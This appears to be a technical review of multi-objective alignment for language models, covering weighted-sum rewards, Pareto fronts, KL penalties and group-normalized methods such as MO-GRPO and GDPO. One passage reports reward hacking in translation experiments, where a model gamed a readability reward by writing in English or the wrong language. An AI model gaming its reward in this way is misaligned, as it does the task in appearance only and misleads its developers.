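# Limits of weighted-sum rewards and Pareto-front methods for aligning language models with several objectives

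## Several rewards, one model: the terms needed

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model for more than one quality at once, such as giving useful answers and avoiding helping people do harm. The usual method is to score each quality separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight, and train the model to raise the total. Critics say this weighted sum misses some of the compromises a model could reach, and makes developers choose one compromise before they have seen any. Some newer methods are meant to map the whole range of good compromises, called the Pareto front.

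Ordinary requests are enough to bring out the conflict. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, use the request "Help me to lower my taxes". Advice on tax evasion would do what the user wants, and it is illegal. Advice to move to a country with lower rates is harmless and, for most people, useless. Suppose two scoring functions rate both answers from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

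| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evade the tax | 8 | 1 |
| Move abroad | 2 | 9 |

An answer that listed lawful deductions might well beat both, so the request itself does not create the conflict. The conflict arises because one set of parameters produces all of a model's answers, and training that raises the average in one column can lower it in the other. Each column is an objective, meaning one quality that the training aims at, and has its own reward function r. J is a model's average score on an objective over many prompts and responses.

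### Where the scores come from

A reward model supplies the scores. It is a language model with a small extra output layer that turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number, r(x, y). Its training data are comparisons: annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, is often easier than writing an expert answer. The standard way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at

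σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under a reward model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the recorded choices, where y⁺ is the chosen response to prompt x and y⁻ is the rejected one. This loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, and a 4 from one reward model may not mean the same as a 4 from another. This causes problems when scores from different reward models are added together.

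With two objectives, annotators have to judge responses on each one. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected two separate datasets. Some crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead has annotators rank the same pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In its example, a question about becoming a serial killer, the fuller and better-structured response ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness.

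Reward models learn the conflict from such data. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, meaning they tended to rank the worse response higher. Training on both datasets together largely fixed this, especially in larger models.

More recently, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reported less encouraging results from 54 reward models trained on the Anthropic data, some on helpfulness alone, some on harmlessness alone and some on both. On easy comparisons of chat answers, the helpful-only models were right 87% of the time, the harmless-only models 18% and the mixed models 88%. On one adversarial test, with pairs in which a response looks helpful but is not, the harmless-only models were right 74% of the time, the helpful-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%. On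 both tests, the mixed models scored about the same as the helpful-only models, so they lacked the harmless-only models' accuracy on the adversarial pairs. All 54 are small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. The size trend that Bai and colleagues saw in models of up to 52 billion parameters suggests that the effect may be milder in large models.

### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to change the language model itself. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit the reward model. Finally the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In this last step the language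 model goes by the name of policy, written π(y|x): the probability of response y given prompt x. The training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new one favours text that the old one would rarely have produced. The strength β is for the developer to choose: a larger value keeps the policy closer to its start.

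Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that produces other kinds of text can get high scores for bad answers (reward overoptimization). The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

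with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the old one, tilted towards reward. Take the two tax answers, let the starting model give each of them 50%, and reward helpfulness alone. The scores differ by 6. With β = 6 the odds of the evasion answer rise by a factor of e, to 73%. With β = 1 they rise by e⁶, about 403, and the other answer all but disappears.

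Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model by reading that solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

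−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The policy does not have to generate text during training, which makes DPO much simpler to run. Lambert reports that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use similar methods because they are convenient. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls further.

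With several objectives, RLHF can add the reward scores, but DPO's loss needs one preferred response, y⁺, for each pair. The pair in *Safe RLHF* has no single y⁺, because one response wins on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose now that a developer has trained five models and measured the average scores of each. These numbers are invented too.

| Model | Helpfulness J₁ | Harmlessness J₂ | Status |
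| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 1 | on the front |
| B | 7 | 6 | on the front |
| C | 4 | 7 | on the front |
| D | 1 | 9 | on the front |
| E | 6 | 5 | dominated by B |

One model Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. In the table, B dominates E, but no other model dominates another, since every other gain comes with a lower score in the second column. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model dominates. More generally, it is the set of attainable score vectors where no objective can rise without another falling.

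Being on the front is a weak recommendation, since model A qualifies with a harmlessness score of 1. A measured front also depends on which models were trained. A sixth model with scores of 8 and 7 would dominate B, C and E, leaving only A and D of the original five on the front.

### Weights and the weighted sum

To choose among A, B, C and D, someone has to state how much each objective counts. Preference weights do this with non-negative numbers w₁, ..., wₘ that sum to one. A scalarization is any rule that turns several scores into one number to optimize, and the weighted sum, or linear scalarization, is the rule

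w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + wₘrₘ.

In RLHF this total simply takes the place of the single reward, and the KL penalty stays as it was. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a model's average total is w₁J₁ + w₂J₂, so the table is all one needs to find the winners (leaving the KL penalty aside):

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
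| 0.8, 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 5.8 | A |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | B |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 5.2 | D |

Unlike a weighted sum, other scalarizations can give different results depending on whether they are applied to each response or to the model's average scores. Suppose the rule is to take the lower of the two objectives' scores, and a model's responses alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The rule gives 0 for each response but 5 for the model's averages. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, treat these as two different goals, and which one is right depends on whether the user cares about single outcomes or the long run.

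The weights also give only coarse control over the trade-off. B has the highest weighted sum for every harmlessness weight between about 0.29 and 0.67, so a developer who moves the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 gets the same model. Raising the weight slightly above 0.67 increases harmlessness from 6 to 9 but cuts helpfulness from 7 to 1. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a power plant, where doubling the weight on power output does not double the output.

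### Hypervolume

A method that produces several models gives a set of points in score space, one for each model. To compare these sets by a single number, most papers report hypervolume, the volume of score space that the points dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, the reference point and each model's scores form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once.

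With (0, 0) as the reference point, A covers 9 × 1 = 9 and B covers 7 × 6 = 42. They overlap by 7 × 1 = 7, so together they cover 44. D adds a strip 1 wide and 3 tall above B's rectangle, which makes 47. C adds another 3, for a total of 50. E lies inside B's rectangle and adds nothing.

Hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. Moving that point to (−10, −10) raises what A adds to B from 2 to 22 and D's addition from 3 to 33, while C still adds 3. A distant reference point thus favours methods that produce extreme models, even if no user wants them. Hayes and colleagues criticize hypervolume on these grounds, and add that an increase in it does not correspond to any definite gain for a user. They recommend measures based on the user's utility instead.

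### Two complaints against the weighted sum

Model C is on the front, but no weighting selects it, including the three above. C scores higher than B only when harmlessness weighs more than 0.75, and D already scores higher than C once that weight exceeds 0.6. Yet a developer who requires a harmlessness score of at least 7, and wants as much helpfulness as possible within that limit, should pick C. The first complaint about weighted sums is therefore that they may miss some good trade-offs. Five invented models cannot show that this happens in practice, because training selects from a continuum of possible policies, and the shape of that continuum determines which policies a weighted sum can find.

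The other complaint is that developers must choose the weights before training but can see their effect only when it ends. If the result disappoints, or if preferences change, the developer picks new weights and trains again. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process" and object that it leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that should be decided by the people the outcome affects. Developers can instead train models with many different weightings, but this takes much more compute. For their weighted-sum baseline, Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models to cover helpfulness and harmlessness, and they used ten weightings when they added humour as a third objective.

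## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Weighted sums can miss good compromises in any choice from a fixed list of options, a criticism much older than language models. This mostly doesn't apply to a model that samples its responses, at least when average scores are what matter. In that case, weighted sums can reach every trade-off on the front, but they give the developer little control over which one training returns.

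### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, whose scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, then A's total is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is always 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no weighting selects C. A and B are also poor substitutes for C, since each scores zero on an objective where C scores 0.4.

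A plot of helpfulness against harmlessness shows why. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the total means sliding this line outward as far as it can go while still touching a response. With equal weights, the line stops where it passes through both A and B, with (0.5, 0.5) halfway between them and C below the line. At any other slope, it stops at A or B alone. The line can stop only on the outer hull of the points, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. Points on the front that such a line can touch are called supported points, which include A and B but not C.

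Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, argued geometrically that weighted sums find points in all parts of the Pareto front only when its curve is convex. When the goal is to maximize scores, this means a front that bulges outward and has no dents.

Geoffrion (1967) proved in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* that, under two conditions, every "properly efficient" option maximizes some weighted sum with all weights positive. An option is properly efficient if it is on the Pareto front and there is a limit to how much one objective can gain per unit that another loses. The first condition is that the options form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two options is also an option. The second is that each objective is concave, so that a blend of two options scores at least as high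 as the same blend of their scores.

Conversely, whatever maximizes a sum with positive weights is properly efficient, even if neither condition holds. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the limit is 4, because an alternative that gained more than four points on the second objective for each point lost on the first would have a higher total.

The word "properly" excludes very little. Take a front shaped like a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Near (1, 0), a small step along the circle raises the second score while barely lowering the first, and the gain per unit lost grows without limit as the step shrinks. No pair of positive weights therefore selects that endpoint, but positive weights do select points as close to it as one likes. Geoffrion shows that the same holds for every excluded point when the objectives are continuous and concave and the set of options is convex and includes its boundary.

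Three separate responses don't meet the first condition, since nothing lies halfway between A and B.

### What sampling changes

A language model samples its responses, so it can give A half the time and B the other half. This policy averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. C is therefore no longer on the Pareto front once random policies are allowed.

The same argument works for any number of responses. A policy's average score on objective i is

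J_i(π) = average over prompts x of Σ π(y|x) r_i(x, y),

where the sum runs over all responses y. The probabilities enter this formula only as multipliers. If a policy follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its average scores are therefore exactly λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂). Every point on the line between two attainable score vectors is attainable too, which makes the set convex, and Geoffrion's theorem applies.

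The proof is short because it treats a whole response as one action. When a robot walks, each action changes the situations that follow, so blending two policies at every step does not necessarily blend their scores in the same proportion. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the attainable set is also convex in this sequential setting, for policies that choose actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular, and they cite the guide by Hayes and colleagues as one place where the belief appears.

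Their running example has two states and two objectives. In state 0 the policy can collect a reward of (1, 5) or (5, 1), and in state 1 it can collect (10, 1) or (5, 2). After each step the system switches state half the time, whatever the policy chose, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Starting from state 0, the four policies that never randomize have these values:

| Reward taken in state 0 | Reward taken in state 1 | First objective | Second objective |
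| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | 4 | 8.5 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | 6.5 | 8 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | 10 | 2.5 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | 12.5 | 2 |

None of the four dominates another, but no weighting selects the third, just as no weighting selects response C. A policy that always takes (10, 1) in state 1, and takes (5, 1) in state 0 eleven times out of twelve, reaches (12, 2.5) and dominates the third.

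*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the result for problems with finitely many states, actions and steps. The attainable set in these problems is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, so among policies that may choose actions at random, the Pareto optimal ones are exactly those that maximize some weighted sum with all weights positive. Among deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, every policy that maximizes such a sum is still on the Pareto front, but some policies on the front maximize no weighted sum.

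The textbook warning and the newer theorems are therefore about different questions. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues had already classified problems in a similar way in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2013). They argue that a full solution can be a single policy, a convex hull or a Pareto front, depending on the scalarization and on which policies the user allows.

Randomizing also helps the developer in the previous section who needed a harmlessness score of 7 and had five invented models to choose from. The only model between the extremes that qualified scored (4, 7), and no weighting selects it. If the developer instead sends a random third of prompts to the model that scored (1, 9) and the rest to the one that scored (7, 6), the average scores are (5, 7). This is one point more helpful than the (4, 7) model and equally harmless, but it requires running two models.

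### Coverage without control

A policy that gives A with probability p and B otherwise has the weighted total

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)p.

At w = 0.5, the score doesn't depend on p, so every mixture of A and B scores 0.5. At w = 0.501 the best choice is p = 1, so the model always gives A, and at w = 0.499 it always gives B. A developer who wants the model to give A 70% of the time can make that policy optimal only with equal weights, which make every other mixture optimal too.

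In the two-state example, a weighted sum gives (4, 8.5) when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, (6.5, 8) when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) when it is higher. The mixtures on the front are optimal only at the two boundary weights, 1/6 and 1/2. Lu and colleagues observe that a developer would not know how to find those weights, that the slightest error would give a corner of the front instead of a mixture, and that even the exact weight would return an arbitrary policy from among those that tie. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this limit of weighted sums with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). They prefer Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can single out each mixture with its own weights.

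Training on a weighted sum also doesn't reward an algorithm for randomizing. The weights merge the objectives into one reward, and Roijers and colleagues recall the standard theorem that single-objective problems always have a deterministic optimum. Lu and colleagues blame both this bias towards determinism and the numerical instability for the fact that many earlier algorithms found no more than a few points on the front.

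One remedy is to reward the policy for being random. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same three options, with scores of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). They want the policy whose lower average score is as high as possible, which is a coin flip between the two extremes, averaging (1.5, 1.5). Their first method finds the right weights, one half each, but then takes the best action under them, which is one of the extremes and has a lower score of 0. They then add a bonus of strength α for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. With this bonus, the policy chooses each extreme with probability 1 / (2 + e^(−1/(2α))), which is 49.8% at α = 0.1.

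Lu and colleagues prove a general version. Adding entropy, or any other strongly concave function of the action probabilities, to every objective curves the flat faces outward. Each weighting then has exactly one best score vector, a small change in the weights moves that vector only slightly, and varying the weights still reaches every point on the altered problem's front. On four simulated robots, their method learned faster and scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods. But the added term distorts the problem, and on a one-legged hopping robot, the strongest of the four settings they tried lowered the final performance.

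### What the KL penalty changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes a term of this kind, the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model gives every response the same probability, this penalty is equivalent to a reward for entropy. With any other starting model, it pulls the policy towards that model's distribution over responses.

The previous section gave the best policy for a single reward. With several objectives, the weighted score s(y) = w₁r₁(y) + ... + wₘrₘ(y) takes the place of that reward (for one prompt, left out of the notation), and the best policy is

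π_w(y) = π₀(y) · exp( s(y)/β ) / Z.

To check this, solve the formula for s(y), as DPO does for the reward, and put the result into the training objective, the average of s(y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_w).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_w, so each weighting has exactly one best policy.

The ties are gone. With A and B as the only responses and an even start, the odds of A against B are exp((2w − 1)/β), which gives

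P(A) = σ( (2w − 1) / β ).

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive the same rule for two responses: each update shifts the log-odds by the difference in weighted score, multiplied by a step size that corresponds to 1/β. How much control the developer gains depends on β, as the values of P(A) show:

| Weight w on helpfulness | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
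| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who wants A 70% of the time can now get it by setting w = 0.542 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the same result requires w = 0.504, and the sudden jump has nearly returned. At β = 1, P(A) changes gradually with w but never exceeds 73%, even when harmlessness has zero weight. A stronger penalty thus makes P(A) easier to control but narrows its range. Models trained at evenly spaced values of w will also be very unevenly spaced in P(A).

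Once C is included again, the result depends heavily on the starting model. From an even start over all three responses, with β = 0.1 and equal weights, C ends at 16%, and no weighting raises it above the third it began with. If the starting model instead gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the same training leaves C at 95%. The coin flip's KL divergence from this starting model is log 50, about 3.9. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty of 0.39 lowers the coin flip's score from 0.5 to 0.11, far below C's.

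One might suspect that a limit on KL puts dents back into the front. It does not. Let the attainable policies be those with KL(π ‖ π₀) of at most some budget κ, and take two of them, π₁ and π₂. Each response contributes π₀(y) · t log t to the divergence, where t = π(y)/π₀(y), and t log t is a convex function. A mixture's divergence therefore can't exceed the same mixture of the two divergences:

KL( λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂ ‖ π₀ ) ≤ λ KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + (1 − λ) KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) ≤ κ.

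The mixture stays within the budget, and its average scores lie on the line between those of π₁ and π₂. So the attainable scores again form a convex set, and every compromise on its front maximizes some weighted sum among the policies within the budget. If the model can give only A or B and starts with equal probabilities, a budget of 0.1 allows any P(A) from 0.28 to 0.72. For the model that starts at 98% C, a small budget keeps the attainable scores near (0.4, 0.4), and a policy that almost always gives C can then be best at equal weights.

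Models trained with the same β but different weightings may differ in how far they have moved from the starting model, as well as in their trade-off. For example, from an even start with β = 0.1, the optimum for A and B has a KL divergence from the starting model of 0 at w = 0.5 and 0.33 at w = 0.6.

### Where dents can still appear

These convexity results apply to the set of all stochastic policies, or all those within a KL budget, but a developer can only use policies that a particular network can represent and that training can find.

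Limited capacity can put some trade-offs out of a weighted sum's reach. Suppose a model writes two-letter responses and must choose each letter independently. The response "aa" scores like A, "bb" scores like B, and "ab" and "ba" score like C. The model can always produce "aa" or always produce "bb", but it can't produce each half the time, because the second letter would have to match the first. If it chooses between "a" and "b" with equal probability, each of the four responses appears 25% of the time, and the average score is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45 on both objectives. This point is on the model's front but below the line from A to B, so no weighting selects it. A real language model chooses each word based on the earlier ones, so it can mix two responses evenly on one prompt. The theorems don't establish whether its parameters can represent every mixture of two policies over millions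 of prompts.

Some systems remove the randomness after training by using deterministic decoding, which always outputs the most likely next word. A model that has learned to give A 88% of the time will then always give A. On a single prompt, the original problem with C returns. Averaging over many prompts reduces the problem, because a deterministic model can still answer different prompts differently. Given five prompts like this one, a model that gives A on two and B on three averages (0.4, 0.6), which dominates C.

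Training can also stop short of the optimum. Lu and Jiang argue that it may stall near solutions that favour the easier objectives, for instance when the model gives the best response very little probability. A front drawn through such models can have dents caused by the training rather than by the set of attainable scores.

For this reason, calling a language model's front "non-convex" requires evidence. In their review of earlier work, Lu and Jiang write of recovering the "full (non-convex) Pareto front" but cite no measurement. The 2023 result they are summarizing is evidently the one by Lu and colleagues, who proved that the attainable set is convex. Lu and Jiang fairly object that this guarantee rests on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability, but their objection doesn't show that the front is non-convex. Showing that would require finding a model that no other dominates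 and that lies below the line between two others by more than the noise in the scores. Even then, sending prompts at random to those two models would produce average scores on the line between them, whether the non-convexity came from capacity, decoding or training.

Randomizing between answers would not help users who care about each response. In the tax example from the previous section, a coin flip between the two answers averages 5 on both objectives, but half the users get advice on tax evasion and the other half are told to emigrate. To account for such preferences, *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines Pareto optimality over the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average.

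A user who needs some of both qualities every time may well prefer C to the coin flip. The developer can train for this by changing the reward, for example to the lower of a response's two scores. C then gets a reward of 0.4, while A and B get 0. If the responses start out equally likely, ordinary reinforcement learning makes C the most likely one.

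## Weighted rewards in reinforcement learning: fixed trade-offs and unequal scales

Multi-objective RLHF is the usual way to train a language model on several reward models at once. It applies reinforcement learning to a weighted sum of their rewards, with a KL penalty. Each run produces one model with one trade-off.

### What it costs to cover N weightings

The reward models and the starting model need training only once, but each weighting needs its own reinforcement learning run. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, gives a rough price: 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs for one run of proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm. That is 24 to 36 GPU hours. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, the bill grows quickly with the number of objectives:

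| Objectives | Weightings | GPU hours at that price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | 260–400 |
| 3 | 66 | 1,600–2,400 |
| 4 | 286 | 6,900–10,300 |

Even a fine grid of weightings only samples the Pareto front. *Rewarded soups* (2023) states that revealing the whole front would take infinitely many training runs. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that training a separate model for each weighting takes too much compute to personalize models for many users.

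Published GPU-hour totals for multi-objective RLHF are hard to compare, and they mean little without the number of weightings they cover. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, train a single model that is given target scores in its prompt, and report that this takes about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective RLHF. *MOSLIM* (2025) lists 300 GPU hours for Rewards-in-Context and fewer than 200 for multi-objective RLHF, both with 7-billion-parameter models. The most likely explanation for the difference is that *MOSLIM*'s comparison counts only one weighting. Other choices also affect the totals. *MetaAligner* (2024) includes the training of seven reward models in its count for multi-objective RLHF, while *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 5.1 hours on three workers for training with RLHF.

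### Equal weights, unequal influence

Paying for a run doesn't guarantee the trade-off that the weights suggest. Suppose a developer gives two objectives a weight of 0.5 each. Among the responses that the model writes to a prompt, the two scores are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. The variance of the weighted sum is then

0.5² × 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.05² = 0.0625 + 0.000625.

The first objective supplies 99% of the variance in the total reward. Scoring one standard deviation above average on the first objective adds 0.25 to a response's total reward, while doing so on the second adds 0.025. To give both objectives the same influence, the developer would need weights of 1/11 for the first and 10/11 for the second.

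The optimization itself is working correctly. If a point of reward meant the same on both objectives, the one with larger differences should count for more. But reward models don't share a common unit. The gap between two responses' rewards reflects how consistently annotators chose one over the other, so an objective on which annotators often disagree will tend to have small gaps and little influence on training, even if the developer considers it just as important.

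### Scoring each response against its group

Most recent work on this problem uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. Each response gets an advantage, which says how much better it did than the others:

A = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. PPO needs a second model to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward.

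Dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward does not correct the imbalance between the individual rewards. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. In the example above, this correlation is 0.995 for the first objective and 0.1 for the second. They instead normalize each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two.

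They tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT, a learned metric) and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with the starting model's translations. With Llama-3.2-3B as the starting model, the scores were:

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
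| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to write in English instead. With the other two starting models, GRPO did improve on the original translations, with win rates of 66.0% and 53.0%, but MO-GRPO reached 76.8% and 88.8%.

Part of the problem was a loophole in the readability reward. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs under GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. A heavy penalty for the wrong language cut these rates to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the win rates were then close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. Balancing the reward scales also limits the damage from loopholes that developers haven't noticed and so can't close by hand.

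Balancing rewards can also mean that training achieves little. In a test on general instructions, one reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first reward from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36, while MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 on the first and 0.44 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as the right outcome when rewards conflict. But none of the three models (the starting model and the two trained ones) scores higher than another on both rewards, so that judgment depends on how much one values each reward.

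### What summing first erases

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, uses the same kind of normalization for a different reason. With two responses to a prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the total rewards might be 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another.

| Total rewards | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
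| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO gives a response that earned both rewards no more credit than one that earned a single reward, because a larger gap in total reward also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. GDPO normalizes the rewards separately, so each reward that separates the responses gives the better one 0.71. It then multiplies each normalized reward by its weight, adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

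Without GRPO's division, the two groups would also get different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried leaving it out when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. The trained model followed the format in 0% of its outputs, compared with 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-calling test, averaged 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO over five runs.

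In mathematics, the second reward was for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.8% on problems from the AIME, a US school competition, and 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. After GRPO it scored 23.1%, with 10.8% of answers over the limit, and after GDPO it scored 29.4%, with 6.5% over. GDPO thus shortened this model's answers with almost no loss of accuracy, though two larger models lost accuracy on the AIME under both methods. On easier tests, the two methods often scored within a percentage point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead.

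A more general version of the complaint is less convincing. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captions, with continuous rewards for correctness, coverage and language. They prove that GRPO's advantage depends on a response's rewards only through their sum, so it can't distinguish captions that reach the same total in different ways. But if the weighted sum is taken literally, those captions are equally good. GDPO can rank one above the other, so it optimizes a different objective.

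### Weights that change with the prompt

Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out what that goal is. Write σ_k(x) for the standard deviation of reward k among the responses to prompt x. The normalized advantage is a sum of terms w_k(r_k − mean)/σ_k(x). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the expected update, so if one treats the standard deviations as constants, training raises

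average over prompts of Σ (w_k / σ_k(x)) × (average r_k on that prompt).

The effective weight of reward k is therefore w_k/σ_k(x), which varies by prompt. GRPO also divides by a prompt-dependent number, but it divides the whole sum, so the ratio between the objectives' weights stays as the developer set it.

This can lead to bad trades. Suppose both objectives have equal weight. On prompt 1 the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05, and on prompt 2 they are 0.1 and 0.2. Now consider one change of response on each prompt:

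| Change | First objective | Second objective | In standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | −0.50 | +0.06 | −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +1 − 0.75 = +0.25 |
| Both | −0.40 | −0.09 | |

Each change counts as an improvement under per-prompt normalization, but a model that makes both changes does worse on both objectives. No fixed weighted sum could favour both, because the first change raises the sum only if the second objective's weight is more than eight times the first objective's, and the second change raises it only if that weight is less than eight times as large.

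How often this happens in practice is unclear. Olaleye and colleagues point out that with rewards of 0 or 1 and four responses per prompt, any nonzero standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58, so the weights barely change. Reward models produce continuous scores, which are more susceptible to the problem.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, in which they measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. This amounts to an ordinary weighted sum with weights w_k/σ_k. It prevented the collapse into the wrong language and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They take this as a sign that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing every group. They add that the statistics differ between datasets, so the fixed values can become inaccurate.

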